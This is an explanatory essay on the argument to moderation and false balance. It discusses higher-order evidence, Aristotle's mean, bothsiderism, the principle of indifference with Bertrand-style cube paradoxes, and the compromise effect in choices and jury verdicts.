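# The argument to moderation and both-sides framing, and when splitting the difference is sound

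## What the argument to moderation and both-sides framing are

The argument to moderation is the inference that a middle position is true, or best, because it lies between two opposed ones. Both-sides framing is the practice of describing two sides of a dispute as deserving comparable weight without first checking whether they do. The two often occur together because this description makes the inference look natural.

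Suppose Anna says the last train home leaves at ten and Ben says eleven. A friend who overhears them says it probably leaves at half past ten, without checking a timetable or asking how either of them knows. This is the argument to moderation. The friend's answer depends entirely on the two times Anna and Ben happened to mention, which are called the endpoints. If Ben had said midnight, the friend would have answered eleven. Moving to the halfway point between two positions is called splitting the difference, and people do it with their confidence and their plans as well as with clock times.

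Later another guest asks the host about the train. "Opinions differ," says the host. "Some of us think ten and some think eleven." This is both-sides framing. The host's answer is true, but it leaves out that Anna read the timetable at the station that evening, while Ben is remembering a trip he took last summer. When the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided, as it is here, both-sides framing amounts to false balance, a term best known from complaints about the press.

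The guest now has two times and no reason to prefer either, because the host's answer left out the one fact that would have shown which to trust. Half past ten begins to look like the fair-minded choice. The guest might not choose it, since some people who hear that opinions differ drop the question. And somebody who knows about Anna's timetable might still say half past ten, out of politeness to Ben.

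### A bad argument can have a true conclusion

Philosophers class the argument to moderation as an informal fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems to be better than it really is, and separates formal fallacies from informal ones. A formal fallacy has a recognisably invalid form. The psychologist Robert Thouless (1930) gives an example in *Straight and Crooked Thinking*: all dogs are mammals, all collies are mammals, therefore all collies are dogs. With cats in place of collies, the same form yields the conclusion that all cats are dogs. To find the flaw in an informal fallacy, one has to look at what the argument is about and what the people in it know; writing it out in symbols helps little. The friend's half past ten fails because nothing ties the railway's schedule to the average of two guests' opinions.

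The collie example also shows that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. All collies are dogs, but the argument for this is worthless because its premises would be just as true if collies were cats. In the same way, the last train might really leave at half past ten, later than Anna's estimate and earlier than Ben's. The friend would then be right, but would have given the same answer if the train left at ten.

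So it is a mistake to reply "that's the argument to moderation, so the middle view is false". A middle view may well be right, but it needs the same kind of support as any other view, and being in the middle doesn't provide it. Thouless says he often taught by placing his own view between two others. For example, he explained his view that people have both social and anti-social instincts by contrasting it with the views of Hobbes, who thought humans naturally at war with one another, and Kropotkin, who thought them naturally altruistic. He considered this honest because he objected to each man's view separately and used the two views only to make his own clear. He also thought it dangerously easy to slip from this into recommending a view *because* it is in the middle.

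Lander University's *Nature of Fallacy* defines a fallacy as an argument that either does not prove its conclusion or does not provide evidence for it. The second failure is much more serious than the first. The argument to moderation never proves its conclusion, but two opposed opinions can sometimes give evidence for a value between them. For example, when two people guess a weight by eye and are as likely to guess high as low, their guesses give some evidence that the weight is in between. They do so because of how the guesses were made, and the disagreement alone would not be enough.

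### Three things "the middle" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the word "middle", which can refer to a claim, to a degree of confidence or to an action.

The intermediate claim is that the train leaves at half past ten. Neither Anna nor Ben believes this.

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Having an intermediate credence is different from believing an intermediate claim. A guest who knows only that two sensible people disagree might have a credence of 0.5 that the train leaves at ten and 0.5 that it leaves at eleven. That guest is halfway between Anna and Ben in confidence, but gives no credence to half past ten.

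Compromising by arriving at the station at half past ten would be a bad plan. If Anna is right, the guest will have missed the train by half an hour, and if Ben is right, the guest will wait half an hour. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each time should do as Anna would and arrive by ten, because that risks at most an hour's wait, while arriving later risks a night on the host's sofa.

Sometimes people should compromise on what to do. Suppose everyone has now checked the timetable and knows the train leaves at eleven. Anna is tired and wants to leave the party at nine, while Ben wants to stay until ten. Half past nine may work well, because there is no hidden fact about the correct time to leave. Such an agreement is a settlement, which ends a conflict on terms both sides can accept. Looking at the timetable was a resolution, which ends a conflict by showing which view is right. A weakness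 of settlements is that if Ben expects the group to split the difference, he has a motive to hold out for eleven when he would be content with ten. That demand would be an overcharge, a position more extreme than he really holds, taken because he expects to be met halfway.

Other fallacies also confuse reasons to act with reasons to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of threats. If someone will evict you from your apartment unless you join a demonstration, you have a reason to join it. But if someone will evict you unless you believe that a certain candidate is the best one for office, the threat gives you no evidence about the candidate. The same is true of compromise. Wanting to live peaceably with Ben is a good reason to leave at half past nine, but it isn't evidence about the trains.

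The eight cases that follow depend on this distinction. In some, people have good grounds for a middle action or a middle credence and mistake them for grounds for a middle claim. In others, the middle is sound, and the task is to say which kind of middle it is and why it is sound.

### Evidence about the question and evidence about the evidence

Disagreement seems like it should count as evidence, and philosophers explain how by distinguishing two kinds. First-order evidence bears directly on the question in dispute, as the timetable does. Higher-order evidence is about the state of the evidence, or about how well people have judged it. The fact that Ben has had four beers is higher-order evidence, and so is disagreement among experts on a subject.

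The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) introduces the idea with a pilot, Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wondering whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges, dials and maps are first-order evidence, and she knows that they support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, and the evidence does support that conclusion. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to be at great risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots in her position get such calculations right only half the time.

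Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but many epistemologists think it should still change her mind about the fuel, since it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific relying on that calculation. Others answer that her readings support the same conclusion they supported a minute ago, and that she should go on believing it. The question remains open, and both views have drawbacks. The first requires her to set aside good evidence she still has, while the second lets her stay confident in a conclusion she suspects she reached by bad reasoning.

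The direction in which such evidence shifts belief matters most for the argument to moderation. The entry reports the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo's observation that learning that a red lamp is lighting a wall undercuts a belief that the wall is red but has no effect on a belief that the wall is *not* red. Hypoxia, by contrast, would have cast the same doubt on Aisha's conclusion whatever she had concluded. So if she responds to it, her credence that she has enough fuel drops towards 0.5. This gives her no reason to think that the truth is intermediate and that she has fuel for half the trip, and flying half the distance to Hawaii would not be a sensible compromise either.

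Disagreement can work in the same way. An epistemic peer is someone as well informed as you on a question and as likely to judge it correctly. According to the encyclopedia entry, when a peer looks at the same evidence and reaches a different conclusion, this arguably gives you reason to worry that you have made a mistake. That worry is about your reasoning, and it naturally makes you less sure of your conclusion. Moving to a position between yours and your peer's requires a further reason. There may be one, because another person's opinion can also be direct evidence about the question, much as a second thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature.

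*Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* credits the term "higher-order evidence", as used in discussions of disagreement, to papers by Thomas Kelly from 2005 and 2010, and notes that Richard Feldman was writing of "second-order" evidence in 2005. The survey says the topic itself is as old as philosophy, since sceptics have always relied on the idea that human judgment is imperfect.

### Aristotle's mean is not the midpoint

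One common name for the argument to moderation, the "golden mean fallacy", is unfair to Aristotle, whom defenders of the middle way often have in mind. Book II, chapter 6 of his *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes two kinds of intermediate. If ten is many and two is few, the intermediate "in the object" is six for everybody, because six is equally far from both. The intermediate "relatively to us" is whatever is neither too much nor too little for the person concerned, and it can't be found by arithmetic. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, the trainer will not necessarily order six, which may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner.

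Aristotle holds that virtue aims at the second kind of intermediate. One can feel fear, anger or pity too much or too little, and the mean is to feel them at the right times, towards the right people and in the right way. A great deal of anger could therefore be the mean, if the occasion called for it. He adds that some things, such as envy, theft and murder, have no mean, because their names already imply that they are bad.

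Aristotle writes that the vices fall short of or exceed "what is right", so one has to know what is right before calling anything an excess, just as his trainer has to know something about the athlete before setting his diet. Someone making the argument to moderation instead starts from two positions that people happen to hold, treats them as the excess and the deficiency, and works out the right answer from them.

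### A fallacy with many names

The argument to moderation is a common mistake, but it was late to appear in lists of fallacies. It is not among the fifteen core fallacies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A few scattered remarks come close to describing it. Goethe's *Maxims and Reflections* includes the thought that when two masters of an art differ, "the insoluble problem lies midway between them", though most people would expect to find the answer there. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately described something nearer to both-sides framing, the "fallacy of objections", in which someone shows that there are objections to a plan and infers that we should reject it, without asking whether the objections to rejecting it are stronger.

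Thouless, writing in 1930, believed he was the first to expose the trick of recommending a view as the mean between two extremes, saying he had "never seen [it] recorded". He demonstrates it with a series of political callers. The liberal places his party between the conservatives and the socialists, the conservative places his between the radicalism of the progressive parties and the tyranny of fascism, and the labour canvasser places his between the capitalist parties and revolutionary communism. Finally, a communist speaker correctly points out that communism avoids the extremes of capitalism and anarchism. Supporters of any view can present it as a mean by choosing the extremes, so we cannot decide which view to hold by asking which one is a mean.

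Thouless's second reason was that the truth may lie at an extreme. In his example, one could recommend "two and two makes five" to moderate people as the safe path between the extremists who say four and the extremists who say six. He wrote that the truth is "just as likely" to be at one extreme as in the middle, but his example shows only that it can be at an extreme, not how often it is. His list of thirty-four dishonest tricks has a separate entry for the person who finds "much to be said on both sides" and therefore declines to decide at all, so he recognized that talk of two sides can lead to indecision as easily as to a middle position.

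More names have appeared since: middle ground, false compromise, the fallacy of gray, the fallacy of bargaining and, from social media, "bothsidesism". They do not all refer to the same thing. "Middle ground" describes the position the reasoner reaches, "bargaining" describes something the disputants do to each other, and "bothsidesism" covers both the framing and the conclusions people draw from it.

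The argument to moderation also has a Latin name, *argumentum ad temperantiam*, whose source is unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the Latin names of fallacies to their systematic study in medieval Europe. The dictionary of argumentation at ICAR, a French research laboratory, follows Charles Hamblin, a historian of fallacies, in dating most of the "ad" names to the nineteenth or twentieth century, though *ad hominem* is older and appears in Latin translations of Aristotle. The later date seems more likely for *ad temperantiam*, since nobody has produced an early use of it. The dictionary adds that people still coin names on this pattern and also mock it with names like "*ad bananum*".

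The Latin name was appearing in magazines by 2006, when Madsen Pirie, in *A short guide to winning arguments*, nominated the argument to moderation as England's national fallacy. Pirie imagines two men in a pub, one saying that two plus two equals four and the other six. He advises the reader to suggest that five is probably about right, and predicts that every Englishman present will nod. Thouless had used the same sum in 1930. Pirie concludes that "there is no link between moderation and accuracy", which is a good rule for sums but too sweeping for guessing weights by eye.

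## The number of gods: why disagreement does not put the truth in the middle

The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey imagine two friends arguing about the gods. Hector believes in the twelve Olympians, while Xena, an atheist, believes in none and keeps asking him for evidence. Eventually Hector loses patience. He says she can hardly expect to be entirely right when he believes in twelve, and he suggests they split the difference and say there are six.

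The offer won't change either friend's mind. Xena could agree to *say* there are six gods, but she can't make herself believe it as a favour to Hector. Janus, who has overheard the shouting, has no view of his own to give up. He knows little about gods but thinks he has common sense, and he concludes that the truth is somewhere in the middle, at about six gods.

Janus does this because he thinks people exaggerate when they argue. He reasons that Hector has probably counted too many gods and Xena too few, so a sensible listener should discount both claims. Many people listen to a quarrelling couple this way, and they are often right to.

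### What a midpoint needs

Janus's method works only if the two friends bracket the truth, with one number too high and the other too low, and their errors are about the same size. If Hector is too high by *h* and Xena too low by *x*, the midpoint is off by half the difference between *h* and *x*. Suppose there are eight gods. Hector is four too high and Xena is eight too low, but the midpoint, six, is off by only two. If there are three gods, six is off by three, which is no better than Xena's zero. The midpoint is closer than both friends' numbers only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

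So six beats both friends' answers only if there are between four and eight gods. Janus would need some reason to believe that before he could trust his method, and the shouting hasn't given him one. Nor has he any sign that Xena is shading her number down, as if she privately believed in two or three gods and said "none" for effect. (Hector, if he knew how Janus reasons, could claim twenty-four and bring the midpoint up to twelve.)

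If one of two sides is simply right, moving from that side towards the middle means moving away from the truth. Palomar College's *False Compromise*, an entry in an online table of fallacies, suggests that the fallacy goes back to an 1816 essay by William Hazlitt, more than a century before Thouless, who thought he was the first to expose it. Hazlitt mocks the commonplace critic who believes that truth lies in "the middle, between the extremes of right and wrong".

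### Being half sure of twelve is not believing in six

Suppose Janus has no idea who exaggerates and trusts both friends equally. Like the party guest split between the ten o'clock and eleven o'clock trains, he should then be about half confident that there are twelve gods and about half confident that there are none, leaving a small chance that both friends are wrong. Janus has confused being about half confident in each answer with believing that the number lies in between.

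The confusion is easy to fall into because six is the average of zero and twelve, weighted by his credences. Statisticians call such an average the expected value, but it need not be a likely or even possible value. The expected value of a die roll, for example, is 3.5, which no roll can produce.

Whether Janus should use the average depends on what he needs the number for. If there is a prize for naming the exact number of gods, he should say zero or twelve, since either gives him about an even chance and six gives him almost none. If he must pay a drachma for each god his answer is off by, his choice makes no difference on average, because six costs him six drachmas either way, while zero or twelve costs him either nothing or twelve. Six becomes the best answer only if large errors cost disproportionately more. For example, if he pays the square of his error, six costs 36 drachmas and either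 extreme costs an average of 72. Even then, he would be choosing six as a hedge while almost sure it was wrong.

He would also struggle to say *which* six. Nothing in either friend's case favours keeping Zeus and dropping Aphrodite.

The same confusion occurs with questions that matter more. Palomar College quotes a question heard on National Public Radio in August 2019, when forecasters said that Hurricane Dorian could make landfall anywhere between Miami and Charleston. The question was whether it would therefore probably hit Jacksonville, roughly halfway between them. The spokesman for the National Hurricane Center quickly pointed out the mistake. A wide range means that the forecasters don't know where the storm will land, not that it is more likely to land in the middle. Jacksonville's residents would have had reason to worry if the forecasters' models had clustered around their city,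 but its position midway between Miami and Charleston was no reason in itself. Dorian came ashore at Cape Hatteras in North Carolina, well beyond Charleston.

### The argument premise by premise

Many people who overhear a long quarrel don't pick a midpoint at all. Some shrug, some call for more debate, and some decide that anyone with a firm opinion about the gods must be a fanatic. Aikin and Casey think that all these reactions come from the same argument, which they call bothsiderism. It has two phases. The opening phase moves from the dispute to a doubt about the evidence:

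1. People persistently disagree about X.
2. If people persistently disagree about X, that is a sign that the evidence on X is inconsistent, incomplete or unclear, or that people have mishandled the discussion.

The closing phase moves from the doubt to some advice:

3. If there is such a sign, we should be modest in what we believe about X.
4. If we should be modest in what we believe, we should be modest in what we do.
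5. If we should be modest in what we do, we should suspend judgment and action, keep every voice in the conversation, avoid taking sides, or split the difference.

The sign in premise 2 is higher-order evidence, like the altitude that made the pilot Aisha doubt her fuel calculation. Premises 2 and 3 are both reasonable when a question really is open. But they can't both be true when the evidence is clear and somebody keeps objecting out of bad faith or incompetence. We could try to defend premise 2 by counting this as a mishandled discussion, but then premise 3 fails, because another person's bad faith is no reason to be less sure of what the evidence shows.

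Premise 4 fails whenever uncertainty calls for decisive action. A doctor who is only half sure that a feverish child has meningitis starts full antibiotic treatment at once, rather than prescribing half a course or waiting until she is certain.

Premise 5 offers a choice of four responses, so Janus needs a further reason to split the difference before he can conclude that there are six gods. He also can't adopt all four responses, since he can't suspend judgment about the number of gods while believing that there are six.

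Aikin and Casey's main real example is Amy Coney Barrett's 2020 confirmation hearing for the US Supreme Court. Senator Kamala Harris asked Barrett whether COVID-19 is infectious and whether smoking causes cancer, and Barrett said yes to both. When Harris asked whether climate change is happening and threatens air and water, Barrett declined to answer, calling it "a very contentious matter of public debate". Aikin and Casey take her to be arguing that we should suspend judgment because the question is controversial. This may be a little unfair, because Barrett also said that expressing a view would be inconsistent with a judge's role, which is a reason to keep quiet whatever one believes. But they have a good answer. Smoking comes before the courts too, and Barrett was willing to talk about it, so the difference was the public argument about climate change.

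### How much a dispute is worth as evidence

Premise 2 treats any lasting dispute as a sign of poor evidence. How strong a sign it is depends on how likely the dispute would have been if the evidence were good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how much. Call a question settled if the evidence clearly supports one answer. Then:

P(settled, given a dispute) = P(dispute if settled) × P(settled) ÷ P(dispute)

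P(dispute) is the overall chance of a dispute, counting both the settled and the unsettled cases.

Suppose you are 90% confident that a question is settled. You think a dispute would be 95% likely if it were unsettled and 90% likely even if it were settled, because some people would object whatever the evidence showed. Out of 1,000 such questions, 900 are settled, and 810 of those are disputed. The other 100 are unsettled, and 95 of those are disputed. So 810 of the 905 disputed questions are settled, and hearing of the dispute should lower your confidence from 90% to about 89.5%.

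Now suppose that a settled question of this kind has only a 10% chance of being disputed. Then 90 of the 900 settled questions are disputed, along with the same 95 unsettled ones. Your confidence that a disputed question is settled should fall to 90 out of 185, or about 49%, whereas in the earlier case the dispute should hardly have changed it.

Samuel Johnson makes the same point without the arithmetic in Boswell's *London Journal*, which covers 1762 and 1763. He says that a few objections should not shake a system well settled on positive evidence, because the human mind is limited and "there may be objections raised against anything". If objections are certain whether or not a question is settled, hearing one should not change your confidence.

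These percentages measure confidence that the question is settled, not confidence in the answer. Suppose you would be 99% sure of the favoured answer if the question were settled and 50% sure if it were not. Before the dispute, your credence in the answer is about 94%. After it, your credence stays at about 94% where disputes are common anyway and drops to about 74% where they are rare. Even then, you still favour the same answer.

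The hard part is estimating how likely a dispute would be if the question were settled. Anyone can protect a favored theory by deciding that its critics would have objected anyway, and a person who always does this will never learn from disagreement. It is better to rely on facts that one can check without first deciding who is right, such as whether the critics objected before the evidence came in, whether somebody pays them to object, and whether they have added anything new to the argument or changed their minds about anything.

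The estimate also depends on how listeners behave. Aikin and Casey point out that if listeners treat a continuing argument as a sign of doubt, a side with a weak case gains by keeping the argument going. They call this argumentative free-riding. It makes disputes over settled questions more common, and as they become more common, each one should count less as evidence of doubt.

### Other accounts of the mistake

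In *Elements of Logic*, Whately worried mostly about delay. His fallacy of objections is rejecting a plan merely because there are objections to it. This is useful to people who oppose every reform, since every plan has objections. Radicals can also use it against existing institutions, but the defenders of those institutions have an advantage, because they needn't ask anyone to reject a reform. They can ask people merely to suspend judgment while there are reasons on both sides. There always will be, so the reform never happens, just as a trial that never takes place "becomes equivalent to an acquittal". In a later edition he gave the example of transportation, the practice of shipping convicts to penal colonies. Its defenders would ask what punishment the critics preferred, then object to each one they named.

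This explains well what goes wrong at premise 4, where modesty about what to do ends up favouring the status quo. It applies less to Janus, who has no reform to block and has not put off his decision. Whately's remedy is to weigh the objections on both sides, which can be hard to do fairly. He was mainly targeting critics of Christianity, who he thought were ignoring much stronger objections to their own view that the religion was a human invention. Someone could accept his rule and still disagree with him about which objections are stronger.

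Janus is an almost perfect example of what Grant Sterling calls the middle ground fallacy, in which two people give conflicting views and a third assumes, without offering reasons, that the truth must lie between them. Sterling attributes this to intellectual laziness, though he grants that when opinions form a spectrum, the truth often lies somewhere between the extremes. His account doesn't cover listeners who shrug or call for more debate. It is also slightly unfair to Janus, who does have a reason, since he thinks people exaggerate. But he hasn't checked whether Hector and Xena are exaggerating.

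Andy Wible looks instead at how people describe a dispute. In his fallacy of inflated conflict, someone exaggerates the disagreement in a field in order to dismiss its findings, for instance by citing a few outliers in climate science as if the whole profession were divided. Wible considers this a hasty generalisation. People certainly do this, and correcting the description will often stop it. But Janus still goes wrong even though Hector and Xena disagree as completely as he thinks they do.

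Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe attribute the mistake to switching between two kinds of dialogue without agreement. They distinguish a persuasion dialogue, in which people try to resolve a disagreement by giving reasons, from a negotiation, in which they make offers. Switching is legitimate if both people agree to it, just as two chess players may agree to play checkers on the same board. A person commits the fallacy of bargaining by switching without the other's agreement and making an offer when they should have given an argument. In Walton and Krabbe's example, a doctor gives a patient medical reasons to quit both smoking and drinking, and the patient replies that he will quit smoking as long as he can have a glass of wine once in a while.

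Aikin and Casey raise two objections. The first is that a fallacy should be able to fool somebody, and the patient's reply sounds more like a joke than like reasoning anyone could fall for. They think the patient is really telling the doctor that he won't manage to give up both. If the doctor's reasons leave room for a little wine, that is useful to know; otherwise it is a diversion. The second objection is that Janus isn't in the conversation, so he can't have switched it from argument to negotiation.

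The objection about Janus seems decisive. The one about the patient is weaker, because in a long argument people do slide from giving reasons into trading concessions without noticing, especially when they are tired and want to go home. Hector seems to have done just that. So Walton and Krabbe have a good explanation of Hector's offer and no explanation of Janus's belief. (Krabbe and Jan Albert van Laar have since defended switching to negotiation openly when a practical decision has to be made.)

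Aikin and Casey hold that bothsiderism is a mistake in reasoning *about* arguments. *Bothsiderism*, an early abstract by Casey, describes a "norm of balance" for how people should respond when there are several arguments on a question. The norm is at its best when people hear both sides of a story, and at its worst in cases like that of the Texas teacher who asked students to list the positives and negatives of American slavery to give a "balanced view". Someone who misapplies the norm mistakes a fact about the debate, such as how long or heated it has been, for a fact about the evidence.

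This account covers more cases than its rivals because it applies to both participants and bystanders, whether they suspend judgment or split the difference. The same authors later extended the approach. ArgLab's *Fallacies of Meta-Argumentation*, the abstract of their colloquium talk, groups bothsiderism with the straw man (misrepresenting an opponent's argument) and with fallacies about free speech. *What About Whataboutism?* (Casey and Aikin, 2024) treats replies of the form "but what about...?" similarly.

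The drawback of this breadth is that it groups two different mistakes together. A person who suspends judgment because of a dispute may be making only one mistake, overestimating what the dispute shows about the evidence. If they corrected that estimate, their reasoning would be fine. Janus has made a further mistake that correcting the estimate would not fix. Even if Hector and Xena were equally learned, equally honest and working from evenly divided evidence, he would still have no reason to believe in six gods.

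### When a bystander should be less sure

Aikin and Casey accept that the reasoning is sometimes good. They think uncertainty is appropriate when there is evidence that a disagreement is legitimate. They also follow John Stuart Mill in treating open discussion as the default, because no one is infallible and people who know only their own side of a question don't know even that side well.

Giulia Terzian gives an example in *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance*. You find an unsigned painting among your late grandmother's belongings and take it to the only two painting experts in an art history department. One says that it is by a famous artist and the other says that it isn't. You know very little about art and have no reason to trust one expert over the other. It makes sense to suspend judgment for now and avoid selling the painting cheaply, but the disagreement is no reason to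 conclude that the artist painted half of it. The truth could lie in between if one of his pupils painted it, but you would want evidence of a pupil before believing that.

Terzian then changes the story so that you read about two such experts in a newspaper, which doesn't mention that one of them relies on a method most art historians reject. You have no way of knowing this, so the two cases look the same to you and you suspend judgment again. This time it is a mistake, because the experts' opinions don't deserve equal weight. Terzian argues that people in this position may be responding rationally to misleading evidence, and that most of the blame belongs to whoever presented the dispute as even.

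This is a fair challenge to calling the reader's reasoning a fallacy. Like the person whose confidence fell to 49%, a reader who believes that the newspaper seldom reports disputes over settled questions has calculated correctly from a wrong number. The reasoning is still a fallacy if the reader knows that the newspaper always finds someone to disagree.

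## The box factory: why no midpoint is neutral

A customer calls a factory that makes cubic boxes and orders one to hold a statue. The line is bad, and one clerk hears that each side should be one foot long, while another hears three feet. Nobody can reach the customer again, so the clerks agree to split the difference and ask three colleagues what size that would be.

The carpenter measures boxes by their sides and says the midpoint is 2 feet. The painter measures them by the area of each face, which is 1 square foot for the small box and 9 for the large one. Halfway is 5 square feet, which needs a side of about 2.24 feet. The warehouse manager measures them by volume, which is 1 cubic foot for the small box and 27 for the large one. Halfway is 14 cubic feet, which needs a side of about 2.41 feet.

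All three did their sums correctly, yet the manager's box holds 75% more than the carpenter's. Janus went wrong about the gods because he had no reason to think that the number lay between zero and twelve. But the clerks would have three midpoints to choose from even if they knew for certain that the box should be between one foot and three.

### The principle of indifference

The carpenter might defend his answer with the principle of indifference, under which you should give possibilities the same credence if you have no reason to think one more likely than another. The clerks know only that the box is between one and three feet long, so every length in that range should be equally likely. Two feet is then the average of the possible lengths, and the box is as likely to be longer than that as shorter.

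The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), follows Ian Hacking in tracing the first theoretical discussion of the principle to a note that Leibniz wrote in 1678. In the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli used the principle to argue that it is no accident that the planets orbit in nearly the same plane. The six planets then known all orbit within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. If every tilt is equally likely, the chance of this is one in twelve for each planet and about 3 in 10 million for all six.

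Van Fraassen then describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and asks how likely it is that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 centimetre. Going by length, the answer is 1/2. The same cubes have faces of no more than 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so going by area gives 1/4. Their volume is no more than 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so going by volume gives 1/8. One event can't have three probabilities, and van Fraassen calls the example "devastating". It is a simple relative of the paradoxes that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published at the end of the nineteenth century.

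An even spread of credence over one quantity is an uneven spread over another. If the carpenter thinks all lengths from one foot to three are equally likely, he must be about 70% confident that the box holds less than 14 cubic feet. The manager, who thinks all volumes are equally likely, is only 50% confident of that. Yet they have the same information about the box. The carpenter can't say that he is ignorant about its length but knows something about its volume, since anyone who knows one can work out the other.

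### Attempts to save the principle

People have defended the principle by pointing to its successes. The best example is the needle problem of the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon. A needle falls on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If its angle and its distance from the nearest line are both equally likely to take any value, the chance that it touches a line is 1/π, or about 32%. People have tried this many times, and van Fraassen reports that their results agree very well with the prediction.

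This prediction is impressive, but it works because of how needles fall when people drop them carelessly. If someone laid each needle parallel to the lines, there would be far fewer crossings. Anyone who didn't know the needles had been placed that way would apply the principle as before and get the wrong answer. The prediction therefore depends on a fact about how the needles are dropped, which we can't infer from ignorance.

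Most writers on Bertrand's paradoxes have replied that the questions are badly posed, because we can't say how likely a small cube is until we know which quantity the factory varies evenly. Van Fraassen agrees that we need to know this, but he points out that the reply gives up the principle of indifference, whose purpose was to supply a probability when such information is missing.

Another option is to pick the most natural quantity, which for a cube might seem to be length. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* treats the cube factory as a problem about similarity. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities that are alike in some respect, and the hard part is explaining which respect matters. Length seems natural to a carpenter with a ruler, while volume would be the natural choice in a foundry that casts cubes from measured amounts of iron. Both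 choices would be good, but only because we knew something about how the cubes were made.

The most ingenious defence comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, one of several writers who tried to save the principle by refining it. Someone who knows nothing about an object's size should not change their answer when we switch from feet to metres. They should therefore spread their credence evenly over ratios instead of differences, so that a side between 1 and 1.5 feet is as likely as one between 2 and 3. The midpoint is then the geometric mean, the square root of the endpoints' product. For the boxes, this gives a side of about 1.73 feet, and the same box results whether we start from length, area or volume.

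The carpenter, the painter and the manager could all agree if they used the geometric mean. But this method fails for van Fraassen's own factory, which has no smallest cube, because the lower limit on size is zero and so the geometric mean is zero too. It also fails for a puzzle he takes from Richard von Mises, in which a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of wine and water mixed, with at least 1 cubic centimetre of each. The amount of wine ranges from 1 to 9, so its geometric mean is 3. The amount of water has the same range and the same geometric mean, but 3 of water leaves 7 of wine. The ratio of wine to water ranges from 1/9 to 9, and its geometric mean is 1, which gives 5 of each.

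Five looks like the best of these, because swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the puzzle unchanged. The principle of indifference is most convincing when there is a symmetry like this, as between the faces of a well-made die, but few disputes have one. A one-foot box and a three-foot box are not interchangeable, and the clerks would do better to think about the statue. If it is nearly three feet tall, none of the compromise boxes will hold it, so they should send the three-foot box with plenty of straw to fill any spare room.

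### Halfway between two policies

The same problem arises whenever people can measure a policy in more than one way. Suppose a legislature is setting a minimum fuel economy for new cars. One party proposes 10 miles per gallon and the other 40. They meet halfway at 25, and each seems to have given up the same amount.

The midpoint changes if the parties count fuel burned instead of miles per gallon. A car that travels 10,000 miles a year burns 1,000 gallons at 10 miles per gallon and 250 gallons at 40. Halfway between those amounts is 625 gallons, or 16 miles per gallon. At 25 miles per gallon, the midpoint on the other scale, the car burns 400 gallons, so the party that asked for 40 gets four fifths of the saving it wanted. European drivers measure fuel use in litres per hundred kilometres, so a European mediator could propose the equivalent of 16 miles per gallon without meaning to favour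 anybody.

Unlike the clerks, the legislators can choose between midpoints by asking what the rule is for. If the aim is to burn less fuel over the distances people drive, they should count gallons. If they are buying army trucks and care how far each can go on a full tank, 25 miles per gallon is halfway. But the parties often want different things. Carmakers may care mostly about cost, which might rise slowly up to 20 miles per gallon and steeply after that, giving yet another midpoint.

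Midpoints can differ even more for estimates of risk. Suppose one engineer puts the chance that a dam will fail this century at 1 in 10, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric mean is 1%, which is a tenth of the higher estimate and ten times the lower one. Someone who thinks of the estimates as "one in so many" might average 10 and 1,000 and get 1 in 505, or about 0.2%. The largest of these midpoints is about twenty-five times the smallest, a difference that could easily decide whether the town below the dam should move.

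There can be good reasons to choose one midpoint over the other. If the townspeople are half confident that the first engineer has the chance exactly right and half confident that the second does, they should put the chance that the dam will fail at about 5%, because they are equally likely to be facing a risk of 10% and a risk of 0.1%. But if they know that engineers tend to be wrong by multiples, and are as likely to put a risk ten times too high as ten times too low, 1% is the more sensible estimate. Both arguments rely on knowledge or assumptions about the engineers beyond the fact that they disagree.

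### The pull of the middle option

A midpoint depends on the endpoints as well as the scale, so agreeing on a scale isn't enough to fix it. When Ben's guess about the last train changed from eleven to midnight, the friend's answer changed too. People make a similar mistake when they choose from a list, even if nobody has asked them to split the difference.

Itamar Simonson showed in 1989 that products tend to gain buyers when they become the middle option, which he called the compromise effect. He thought that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can justify, and a middle option is easy to justify. Simonson and Tversky later described a more general tendency, extremeness aversion, in which an option is more attractive in the middle of a set than at either end. In one of their studies, people split evenly between two cameras priced at about $170 and $240. When the researchers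 added a third camera at about $470, 57% of people chose the $240 one.

A new camera can take buyers away from the other two, but it is odd for it to *raise* the share of one of them. One possible explanation is that shoppers who know little about cameras reasonably take the range in the shop as a clue to what other people buy, and decide that a mid-range camera will suit an ordinary photographer.

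That explanation is much less comforting in a courtroom. In *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996) ran five experiments to test whether legal decisions follow the standard assumption that our ranking of any two options should not depend on which others are available. The assumption failed in two ways. One was the compromise effect, in which mock jurors in a homicide case were more likely to choose a verdict when it was the middle option than when the same verdict was at an extreme. Yet whether a killing was murder depends on what the defendant did and how the law defines murder, and adding a graver charge to the list changes neither. A juror might take the graver charge as a sign of how seriously the prosecutors view the case, but the prosecutors' opinion isn't supposed to count as evidence.

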